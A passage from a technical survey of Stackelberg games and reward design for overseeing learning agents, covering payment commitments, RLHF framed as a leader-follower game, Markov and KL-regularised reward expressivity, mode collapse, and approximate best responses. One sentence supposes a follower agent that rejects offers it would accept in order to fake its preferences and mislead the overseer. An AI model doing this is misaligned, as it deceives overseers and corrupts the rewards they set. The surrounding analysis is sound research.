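maximise *u*ᴸ(*x*, *j*) − *e*, subject to *u*ᶠ(*x*, *j*) + *e* ≥ *u*ᶠ(*x*, *k*) for every other response *k*.

If the follower has *n* responses, there are *n* − 1 of these constraints, and the probabilities must also sum to 1. By the counting rule, some best solution uses at most *n* of the overseer's actions, or *n* − 1 if she makes a payment. In the example, the follower has three responses, and the overseer makes a payment and uses two actions. With more responses, an overseer who has to pay for changes in behaviour may need more than two outcomes, even if she only wants the highest expected payoff.

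Finding the best commitment is harder for an overseer of several agents. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that it is NP-hard with just two followers who move simultaneously, even if the leader has a single action and so chooses only the payments. If the leader can also send the followers signals that depend on her action, she can find the best commitment efficiently for any number of followers.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, show that an outside party who cannot change the rules of a game can sometimes steer the players by promising extra payments it never has to make. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half as much. The outside party wants them to use different servers, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both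 choose the fast server and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does, so they use different servers and the outside party pays nothing.

In general, the least an overseer must pay to bring about a particular combination of actions is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by switching while the others stay put. Getting both agents onto the slow server would cost 8, since each could gain 4 by leaving. Getting both players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma would cost 2. The cost is zero exactly when the combination is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which another strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. With a single agent, the overseer has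 to pay the full amount that the agent gives up, because no other player's choice can release the overseer from a promised payment.

These results hold only if the players trust the promises and the outside party can see what the players do. If the outside party wants the players to randomise, it also has to see their probabilities. Monderer and Tennenholtz think this is realistic for a system administrator who runs users' programs and can read their code. An overseer of a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

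In *K-Implementation*, the money comes from outside the game. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* studies players who finance their own payments, so a promise has to be worthwhile for the player who makes it. It cites earlier work showing that such payments can lead to an inefficient outcome even when everyone has full information and writing contracts costs nothing.

A leader who rewards the follower must also know how large a reward the follower will accept. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025) let the leader learn this by seeing which offers the follower accepts. The players value several goods to different degrees, so a leader who likes apples can offer bananas to a follower who prefers them. Srisawad and colleagues proved that a method which values information for later rounds eventually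 finds the best offer if the game continues indefinitely. But they assume that the follower considers only the current round. A follower who looks ahead could refuse offers it would be glad to accept, so that the leader thinks it needs larger ones. An agent that did this would mislead the overseer into setting rewards to suit faked preferences.

### Why AI papers disagree about who leads

Papers that describe AI training as a Stackelberg game differ on who the leader is. Wang and colleagues treat the provider of the reward model as the leader, because the provider chooses a reward knowing how the language model will respond.

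*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) makes the opposite choice and treats the language model's policy as the leader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the policy to score well on it. In the iterative version, they keep retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs. The paper treats the policy as the leader because it influences the data that will shape its future rewards, and the reward model adapts to those data. It argues that this description fits best when the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists two earlier methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that also make the policy the leader.

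Each choice of leader makes sense for the process it describes. The party who wrote the reward moves first when the reward stays fixed while the policy adapts, but the policy moves first when the reward model adapts to each new policy.

In other papers, both players are policies. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the answer and tries to improve on it. Because the follower sees the actual answer and not just the leader's probabilities, the leader gains nothing by randomising. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also shows the follower the leader's answer, and it starts both players from the same small language model. It trains the follower at 2.5 times the leader's learning rate, which should help the follower keep up as the leader changes.

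The word "leader" causes some of the confusion. In *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, the follower who constructs his own payoffs is the "conceptual leader" of a larger game, because he chooses the payoffs first and the leader then chooses her best commitment against them. The reward designer whom Wang and colleagues call the leader also chooses the payoffs first. In the two-outcome theorem's terms, that designer is the payoff-setter, and the game has no second party whose commitment the designer needs to influence.

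Iterative RLHF comes closer to the theorem's structure. If the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, then the developer who chooses what the reward model minimises is the payoff-setter. The developer could then ask which results could be the policy's best commitment, given what the policy can guarantee itself against any reward model. The existing proofs don't cover this case, because they assume finite games with exact best responses. Both players here are neural networks with continuous parameters that training adjusts only approximately.

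## Which outcome distributions a reward can produce

When an overseer writes the agent's reward and faces no outside leader, the outcome distributions she can produce depend only on how the agent responds to the reward. If the agent maximises expected reward exactly, she can get any single outcome, but she can't guarantee a particular mix of outcomes. If the training method also penalises departures from the agent's starting behaviour, then for almost any mix she can choose a reward that makes it uniquely best, although training doesn't always reach it.

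### An agent that maximises exactly

Suppose a tutoring program responds to each question with a hint, a worked example or the full answer, and the overseer assigns a reward to each response. The program's expected reward is the average of the three rewards, weighted by how often it gives each response. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, and this one equals the highest reward only if the program never gives a response with a lower reward. So if hints earn a reward of 1 and the other responses earn 0, the only optimal policy is to always give a hint.

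Now suppose she wants 60% hints, 30% worked examples and 10% full answers. This mix is optimal only if all three have the same reward. But then every other mix of the three is optimal too, including giving the full answer every time. The same is true of any target distribution with more than one possible outcome. The agent might happen to produce it, but no reward makes it uniquely best. In the Stackelberg games, a mix could be the only equilibrium result because the leader did the mixing and the follower's threat made the leader prefer exact proportions. Here the agent does the mixing and faces no such threat.

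Ties of this kind are normal in current training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

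### Tasks with several steps

In longer tasks, the overseer usually writes a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal policies under some Markov reward. The set must consist of all policies, including random ones, that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. A reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other makes these policies optimal. So no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

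The condition also rules out some tasks that involve no randomness. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which sets of deterministic policies a reward can make optimal while leaving every other deterministic policy worse. One of their counterexamples has the same structure as a task in which the tutoring program handles two questions in a row and should give a hint on one and the full answer on the other, in either order. Let *h*₁ and *f*₁ be the rewards for a hint and a full answer on the first question, and *h*₂ and *f*₂ those on the second. If both orders are optimal, *h*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ + *h*₂ both equal the maximum, *V*. Together they add up to 2*V*, and so do the reward for two hints, *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the reward for two full answers, *f*₁ + *f*₂. Neither can exceed *V*, so both equal *V*, and the two policies she wanted to exclude are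 optimal as well.

A reward for the whole session removes this obstacle, because the overseer can give 1 to the two sessions she wants and 0 to the rest. Reward models for language models can give rewards this way, since they score complete responses. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly because rewards that depend on the history become much harder to learn from as the history grows. A reward for the whole session still gives the two orders the same score, so the overseer can't make the agent alternate between them.

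She could also use a weaker requirement: every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not score the same. This makes more tasks possible. If the only unacceptable policy is to give two full answers in a row, she can reward hints slightly more than full answers on both questions. But an agent that exactly maximises this reward will always give two hints, so the reward ranks the policies correctly but doesn't produce a spread of them.

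Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear programme then finds the reward that puts the acceptable policies ahead of the others by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward works. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only a fixed, finite set of values. A single reward may also fail to work across several environments even when each has a suitable reward of its own, so the overseer needs to know where the agent will operate.

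They tested the method on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) later found necessary and sufficient conditions for a suitable reward to exist, and showed that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

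The agent may already have its own reward. In research on policy teaching, an interested party can add limited rewards to states but cannot otherwise control what the agent does. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, proved that finding the incentives that lead to the most valuable behaviour for the interested party is NP-hard. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, showed that the problem is a linear programme if the party knows the agent's reward and already knows which policy it wants. Each constraint that makes the agent prefer that policy to an alternative is linear in the incentives, and the party no longer has to search over policies.

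A designer who doesn't know the agent's reward can guess it, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what the agent does. An unexpected response rules out the guess and others like it. In Zhang and Parkes's experiments, a few rounds were generally enough to find the best incentives. Dufton and Larson extended the approach to several agents in a shared environment, where any incentive meant for one agent affects them all. They worked out when a single set of incentives can lead all the agents to follow the same policy.

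Policy teaching has the same problem with ties. The agent's own reward and the added incentives combine into a single reward function, so the interested party can't make a random policy uniquely optimal.

### An agent held close to its starting behaviour

Developers usually train language models with a penalty for moving away from a base policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let *b*(*y*) be the base policy's probability of outcome *y*, and π(*y*) the trained policy's. The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from π, of ln(π(*y*)/*b*(*y*)). It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A KL-regularised agent maximises

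expected *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π ‖ *b*),

where *r* is the reward and β sets how much the penalty matters. The best policy is

*q*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

To see why, we can rearrange this formula to give *r*(*y*) = β ln(*q*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)) + β ln *Z*, and substitute it into the agent's objective. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves β ln *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ *q*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals *q* and negative otherwise, so *q* is the unique optimum. Dymetman uses this identity to argue that we should think of KL-regularised training as matching a target distribution, and only secondarily as maximising a reward.

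The overseer can use the rearranged formula to choose a reward. For any target *q* with the same support as the base policy, she sets

*r*(*y*) = β ln(*q*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)) + any constant,

and the agent's only optimal policy is then *q*. Suppose the tutoring program starts out giving mostly full answers, and β is 1:

| | Base | Target | Target ÷ base | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full answer** | 70% | 10% | 1/7 | 0 |
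| **Worked example** | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| **Hint** | 10% | 60% | 6 | 3.74 |

These rewards depend on how far each share has to move, which may have little to do with how much she values each kind of answer. If the program already gave 60% hints, 30% worked examples and 10% full answers, she would have to reward all three equally to keep those shares. An overseer who can't observe the base probabilities can estimate them by sampling from the base model.

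An outcome such as "hint" covers many possible texts. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the optimal policy changes the total share of hints but keeps the relative proportions of different hints the same as in the base policy.

The target distribution must have the same support as the base policy, because no reward can produce an outcome that the base policy never produces, and no finite reward can eliminate one that it does. A reward can make a rare outcome common, but it has to be large. To raise an outcome's probability from one in a million to one half, the overseer has to reward it about 13.8β more than every other outcome.

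The optimal policy under KL regularisation gives every outcome some probability, but that probability can be far too small for anyone ever to see the outcome. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the formula that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs.

### Rewards with a cap

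Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and *B*. Dividing the formula for outcome *y* by the formula for outcome *z* shows that their target-to-base ratios differ by a factor of exp((*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))/β). The overseer can therefore produce a target only if its largest ratio is at most exp(*B*/β) times its smallest. If a target meets this condition, she can choose the constant so that every reward fits between 0 and *B*. In the tutoring example, the largest ratio is 42 times the smallest, so *B* must be at least β ln 42, or about 3.74β.

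In Wang and colleagues' political example, the base policy favours the left-leaning reply over the neutral one by 9 to 1, and β is 1. For an even split, the neutral reply's reward must be higher by β ln 9, or about 2.2. The user's own values differ by only 1, so using them as rewards leaves the neutral reply less likely than the left-leaning one and gives the user an average value of 1.23. The exaggerated rewards differ by 3, which makes the neutral reply more likely and raises the user's average value to 1.69.

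Wang and colleagues asked which rewards between 0 and *B* give the user the highest average value when the model has more than two possible responses and chooses among them by the KL formula. They proved that the best reward gives *B* to every response worth more to the user than some threshold and 0 to every response worth less. A response exactly at the threshold can get any reward from 0 to *B*. The threshold must equal the average value the user gets under this reward.

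The proof considers a small increase in the reward for one response. This makes that response more likely and every other response less likely, in proportion to their current probabilities. The user's average value changes at the rate

(1/β) × *q*(*y*) × (value of *y* − current average value).

The designer gains by raising the reward of any response better than the current average to *B* and lowering the reward of any worse response to 0. At the optimum, no such change can help, so the better responses must already have reward *B* and the worse ones reward 0.

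Suppose the user of the tutoring program values full answers at 0, worked examples at 2 and hints at 3, and the base shares are the same as before. With β equal to 1 and a cap of 2, rewarding only hints would give an average value of 1.60. Worked examples are above that average, so they should get the full reward too. This raises the average to 1.77, with 24% full answers, 51% worked examples and 25% hints. With a cap of 3, rewarding both would give an average above 2. Worked examples are below that average, so the best reward is for hints alone. This gives 24% full answers, 7% worked examples and 69% hints, with an average value of 2.21.

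These two reward levels are unrelated to the two outcomes in Chen and colleagues' theorem. All three kinds of answer keep positive probability in both cases, because the optimal policy always has the same support as the base. Two levels are enough only if the designer wants the highest average value. A designer who wants particular proportions needs a separate level for each different target-to-base ratio, so the 60/30/10 example needs three.

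To find the threshold, Wang and colleagues sample responses from the base model and choose a trial threshold. They give each response whose value is above it exp(*B*/β) times the weight of each response below it. They then raise the threshold if the weighted average value is higher than it, and lower it if the average is lower. Because a hard threshold is sensitive to small errors, they replace it with an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to *B*.

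They tested the method on two ways of steering a model while it writes, without retraining it. Reward-guided search (ARGS) scores candidate next words with the reward model, and controlled decoding (CD) trains a separate network to predict the final reward. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and SHP, two sets of human preference data, and the models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on 1,000 test prompts, according to the reward model that stands in for the user:

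| | No steering | ARGS | Shaped ARGS | CD | Shaped CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF, Qwen** | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| **SHP, Qwen** | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| **HH-RLHF, Llama** | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
| **SHP, Llama** | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

The Llama experiments left out CD because it brought no improvement even with the original reward. GPT-4 judged the shaped method's answers to be at least as good as the unshaped method's in 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The shaped method also outscored the unshaped one in all three tests scored by a different reward model, and in a test with a 27-billion-parameter model.

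The experiments are good evidence that shaping the reward helps, but only indirect evidence for the theorem. When calculating the threshold, Wang and colleagues capped the weight on better responses at 2 for numerical stability, although their settings could require a weight of more than 100. This cap lowers the threshold towards the base model's average. Using that average as the threshold did somewhat worse, with scores of 3.30 for ARGS and 3.18 for CD on the SHP prompts with Qwen. The methods also chose words greedily instead of sampling them, and the diversity score counted repeated phrases in the text. So the experiments don't show whether a model's answers to the same prompt would follow the distribution the formula predicts.

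### Whether reward training narrows a model's outputs

Other researchers have measured the spread of outputs after training, usually on problems with many correct answers. A common measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that training with verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@*k*. Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@*k* for large *k* ended up lower than the base model's.

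Part of the explanation could be that the optimal policy is itself narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, specify a target distribution concentrated on a few outputs. For example, suppose the base model gives one correct answer 9% of the time and the only other correct answer 1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, the formula keeps the first nine times as likely as the second, however strong the reward is. As β approaches zero, their shares approach 90% and 10%.

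But this can't explain a pass@*k* below the base model's. Under the formula, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones makes every correct answer more likely. This raises the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a question, whatever *k* is. If pass@*k* falls on questions like those in training, the trained model must have missed the optimum of its objective.

In a toy experiment by Dymetman, a model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol using only the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. It therefore can't reproduce the base model's distribution over correct sequences.

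Dymetman trained the model on the KL-regularised objective with different values of β. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on the sequence 0, 0, 0 alone. With a weak penalty, even a small gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, and this model can most easily be correct by always writing the same correct sequence. A model of the same kind could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution. Collapse also occurred when Dymetman used a model that could represent the ideal distribution, because training rewarded correctness so steeply at the start.

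Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the learning process. For a standard form of policy trained by gradient ascent on expected reward, they prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the rest are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have an *a* of 0.4, so the logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. The more common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal.

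Collapse requires some outcomes to have lower rewards than others, so Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable. If every outcome had the same reward, each *a* would be zero and the ratio wouldn't change. In practice, though, rewards nearly always differ. The theorem also applies only to maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty changes that objective. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training with an unreliable checker, finds that without a penalty the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, while any positive penalty leads to a single stable share in between.

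In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves through a grid to one of two end points, A and B, which give equal rewards. There are 35 paths to A and 7 to B. They trained the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and added a bonus for random behaviour. The agent found both end points early on but eventually went to A nearly 100% of the time. If the base policy made all 42 paths equally likely, the KL-regularised optimum would reach B one time in six. The comparison is rough because the bonus isn't identical to the KL penalty, but the agent reached B much less often than the formula would suggest.

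*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising the KL penalty in GRPO to 0.04 delayed training collapse on mathematics problems but substantially lowered accuracy, because the model stayed too close to its base policy.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

Several groups have responded by changing the training objective. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it, so that common outcomes earn less each time they occur. They show that training then leaves the policy unchanged, on average, when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An overseer who wants 60% hints, 30% worked examples and 10% full answers could set rewards of 6, 3 and 1, without knowing the base probabilities. On average, the updates are the same as those from maximum-likelihood training on examples in the target proportions. This avoids the tie problem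 because the training procedure keeps adjusting the effective reward as the agent's policy changes.

They tested the method, IPS-GRPO, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems for which researchers know every valid answer. The table gives the share of valid answers that the trained language model produced, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to match a distribution set by the rewards:

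| | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal graphs** | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| **3D structures** | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| **Boolean programs** | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The approach also worked for designing molecules. Within 10,000 evaluations, it found 1,580 different molecules that scored at least 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, a leading method for the task. Under a second scoring rule, with a threshold of 0.80 and 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478, compared with about one for REINVENT.

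A method can find many valid answers without producing them in the chosen proportions. Sinha and colleagues measured the proportions in a grid world where they knew the target distribution. In two dimensions, their method's distance from the target was about one-ninth of GRPO's. In four dimensions, the improvement was smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052 for GRPO.

Other methods keep the KL penalty but change what it applies to. The ordinary penalty penalises the model for moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, which is the purpose of the training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) penalises only changes in the distribution among the rewarded outputs. On mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty of similar strength and preserved the variety among the rewarded outputs.

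GX-Chen and colleagues change the objective so that the target covers all high-reward outputs evenly. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another in the base policy, the inverted formula shows that the rarer one needs β ln 9 more reward to become equally likely. They report better diversity and performance for both language and chemical models.

Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the divergence matters. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it barely increases when the trained policy drops an output that the base policy produces. The opposite direction averages over the outputs of the distribution to be matched, and penalises such omissions heavily. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute collapse to the usual direction and propose training towards a target distribution over each group of sampled answers.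 GX-Chen and colleagues found that both directions fail if used naively, and that their own change works with either.

In Dymetman's toy experiment, a model fitted by minimizing the divergence in the reverse order kept far more variety, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, barely more than the base model's 35%. A model that can't represent the target distribution must lose either variety or correctness, and the choice of divergence determines which.

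Sinha and colleagues' method estimates each outcome's probability from the group of attempts it has just sampled, so it works only if the same outcomes recur often enough to be counted. On the causal graphs, it recovered 18% of the valid answers with groups of 4, 44% with groups of 16 at the best setting, and 26% with groups of 32 at that same setting. The overseer also has to decide in advance what counts as one outcome. In the grid with 35 paths to A and 7 to B, the trained agent went to both end points at similar rates but used only a few of the paths to each.

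## What an approximate best response changes

Trained models can miss the optimum of their training objective, but the theorems about Stackelberg games assume that the follower always plays a best response. They also assume that he breaks ties in the leader's favour. At many of the targets in the examples so far, the follower is indifferent between several responses, so even a tiny error can lead him to one that ruins the result.

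### Responses that are nearly best

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan and colleagues allow the follower any response whose expected payoff falls short of the best by less than a fixed amount δ. Against a commitment *x*, these responses form the set

BR_δ(*x*) = { *j* : *u*ᶠ(*x*, *j*) > max over *k* of *u*ᶠ(*x*, *k*) − δ }.

The definition doesn't depend on why the follower errs. He may misread the leader's probabilities, be wrong about his own payoffs, or be unable to work out the best response. If he misjudges the expected payoff of each response by less than 0.05, for instance, the response he chooses falls short of the best expected payoff by less than 0.1.

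The strict inequality ensures that the leader has a best commitment in every game. Suppose response 2 always gives the follower 0, while response 1 gives him −1, −δ or 1, depending on whether the leader takes her first, second or third action. She gets 1 if she takes the second action and he plays response 2, and 0 otherwise. If she takes the second action for certain, response 1 is worse for him by exactly δ. If the definition allowed responses that are exactly δ worse, he could play response 1 and leave her with 0. She could prevent this by taking her first action with a small probability ξ, which would give her 1 − ξ. But a smaller ξ would always be better, so she would have no best commitment.

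A cautious leader assumes that the follower will choose the response in BR_δ(*x*) that is worst for her, and picks the best commitment under that assumption. Gan and colleagues call the result a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose the response the leader prefers, but argues that a leader with several followers should be pessimistic, because the equilibrium she prefers may leave some of them worse off than they need to be.

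### Why a mixed target leaves the follower indifferent

The ties in the earlier examples are unavoidable. Suppose (*x*, *j*) is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium for some follower payoffs, and *x* mixes two rows that give the leader different payoffs in column *j*. Then some other response gives the follower exactly the same payoff against *x* as *j* does.

To prove this, suppose instead that *j* were better for him than every other response by at least some positive *g*. Let *R* be the difference between his highest and lowest payoffs in the game. If the leader moves a probability of ε from the row that gives her less to the row that gives her more, the advantage of *j* over any other response changes by at most 2*R*ε. So if ε is below *g*/(2*R*), he still plays *j* and she gains, which means *x* wasn't her best commitment.

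The proof also works if she moves probability to a row she wasn't using. A follower can therefore strictly prefer *j* at an equilibrium only if the leader is getting her highest payoff in column *j*. If several rows give her that payoff, she may mix them while he strictly prefers *j*, but then she has no reason to keep to the intended proportions. A mix can be the unique equilibrium only if the follower is indifferent.

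In the a/b/c game, the payoff-setter's best target is an even mix of a and b with response 1. The constructed payoffs make both responses worth −2 there, so a follower agent built to act on those payoffs has no reason to prefer response 1. If it plays response 2, the payoff-setter's true value falls from 5 to 0, while the leader still gets 2. The payoffs that made a nearby target the unique equilibrium don't help, because the agent is indifferent between the two responses at that target too.

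The payoff-setter can't avoid the tie without ending up with a payoff of 0. The leader's highest payoff in column 1 is at a, and (a, 1) is worth 0 to the payoff-setter, as is every outcome in column 2. In the U/D game, he can avoid a tie without lowering his payoff. The false report that led the leader to play D also left the follower tied, but he could instead report that L is always strictly better than R. The leader would then play U, and he would get the same true payoff of 1, while she would get 2 instead of 3.

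The argument also applies to game trees. If a target includes two outcomes that the leader values differently, and the follower strictly prefers his choice at every node before the point where they split, she can shift a little probability to the outcome she prefers without changing what he does. The even mix of High and Low in the Stop/Quit game fits this, because the follower is indifferent there between staying and quitting. If he quits, his true payoff falls from 3 to 0 and hers from 3 to 2.

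### Mixed commitments in randomly drawn games

Ties of this kind also appear when nobody is manipulating the payoffs. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure (she plays one action for certain) or mixed and unstable.

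The proof divides the leader's possible commitments into flat-sided regions, one for each follower response, containing the commitments to which that response is best. Each region has finitely many corners, which depend only on the follower's payoffs. The leader's payoff is linear within each region, so some corner is always best for her, and random payoffs almost never make two corners equally good. If the best commitment is mixed, it lies on a line between two other commitments. Because it is a corner, no region extends along that line on both sides of it. The commitments on either side must therefore belong to different regions, and the best commitment lies where those regions meet, so the follower has two best responses to it. With random payoffs, these two responses are almost certain to be worth different amounts to the leader.

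Their worked example has the same follower payoffs as the U/D game. If the leader's payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the even mix gives the leader (*a* + *c*)/2 when the follower plays the left column and (*b* + *d*)/2 when he plays the right. These payoffs are equal only if *a* + *c* equals *b* + *d*. In the U/D game they are 1.5 and 3.5.

If the follower's payoffs are random as well, a pure best commitment is almost always stable, because the follower is unlikely to be indifferent between his responses to any single leader action. But particular follower payoffs can make pure commitments unstable too. For example, after the false report in the U/D game, the leader commits to D and gets 3 if the follower plays R but only 1 if the follower plays L.

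Bulinski and colleagues also show that the difference between the two responses is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the chance that her best commitment is mixed and exposes her to a loss of at most *D* is no more than a constant times *D*/*W*, where the constant depends only on how many actions each player has.

This theorem doesn't cover payoffs constructed to exploit a particular leader. It requires the follower's payoffs to be fixed before the leader's are drawn, but the payoff-setter computes his payoffs from the leader's. Its conclusion can also fail for such payoffs. Under the zero-sum payoffs in the a/b/c game, both best responses to the even mix give the leader 2, so the equilibrium is stable by Bulinski and colleagues' definition, even though the payoff-setter could lose 5. The indifference argument does cover constructed payoffs,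 because it holds for any payoffs.

### Leaving the follower a margin

The leader may lose little even when her equilibrium is unstable. Bulinski and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier theorem by the game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, which shows that in almost every game, a leader can get as close as she likes to her equilibrium payoff by moving slightly away from the tie, even if the follower breaks ties against her. But if she puts probability 0.49 on U in the U/D game, R is better for the follower by only 0.02, so a follower who can err by 0.1 might still play L and leave her with 1.49 instead of 3.49. She has to move further from the tie, and how much payoff she loses depends on how quickly R's advantage for the follower grows as she moves.

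Gan and colleagues measure this with the inducibility gap, Δ, the largest number such that, for every follower response, the leader has some commitment that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. (The paper's formula for Δ has the maximum and minimum in the wrong order, which would require one commitment to make every response strictly best at once.) In the U/D game, U makes L better by 1 and D makes R better by 1, so Δ is 1.

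If Δ is greater than δ and the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, caution costs her at most δ/Δ. To see why, let (*x*, *j*) be the ordinary equilibrium and *z* a commitment that makes *j* better than every other response by Δ. She commits to

(1 − δ/Δ)*x* + (δ/Δ)*z*.

Response *j* is at least as good for the follower as any other against *x*, and better by Δ against *z*. It is therefore better by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ against the mixture, so every other response falls outside BR_δ and he plays *j*. The leader still plays *x* with weight 1 − δ/Δ, so she keeps at least that share of her equilibrium payoff. Since the payoff is at most 1, she loses at most δ/Δ. If her payoffs cover a wider range, the bound is δ/Δ times that range.

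In the U/D game with δ at 0.1, *x* is the even mix and *z* is D for certain. The leader puts weight 0.9 on *x* and 0.1 on *z*, so she plays U with probability 0.45 and D with probability 0.55. The follower expects 0.55 from R and 0.45 from L, and this difference of 0.1 is just enough to rule out L. The leader gets 3.45 instead of 3.5. Her payoffs range from 1 to 4, so the general bound allows a loss of up to 0.3. Her actual loss is smaller because she still gets 3 from D when the follower plays R.

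No other commitment guarantees her more against this follower. As δ grows to 1, her best guarantee falls as 3.5 − δ/2, and at δ = 1 she plays D for certain. Just above 1, she can't rule out either response, and the guarantee drops from 3 to her maximin value of 2. Gan and colleagues show that sudden drops like this can't happen while δ is below Δ. They also show that the leader can't rely on the ordinary equilibrium commitment or the maximin commitment as a substitute for the cautious one, by giving a game in which each guarantees her at least 1/4 less on a scale from 0 to 1.

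*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) measures how far a learned follower falls short of a best response but doesn't establish how much the leader loses as a result. For finite one-shot games, one answer is δ/Δ, provided the leader adjusts her commitment.

The follower must also pick a single response that is within δ of the best. If he can randomise and only his average shortfall has to be below δ, he could answer the 0.45/0.55 commitment with L almost every time, which would leave the leader with little more than 1.45. She then needs a wider margin. If she plays U with probability *p*, L is worse for him by 1 − 2*p*, so he can play it with a probability of at most δ/(1 − 2*p*). Each time he does, she loses 2. Her best choice is *p* = 1/2 − √δ, which guarantees her 3.5 − 2√δ. With δ at 0.1, she plays U about 18% of the time and is guaranteed only about 2.87.

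### When no margin is available

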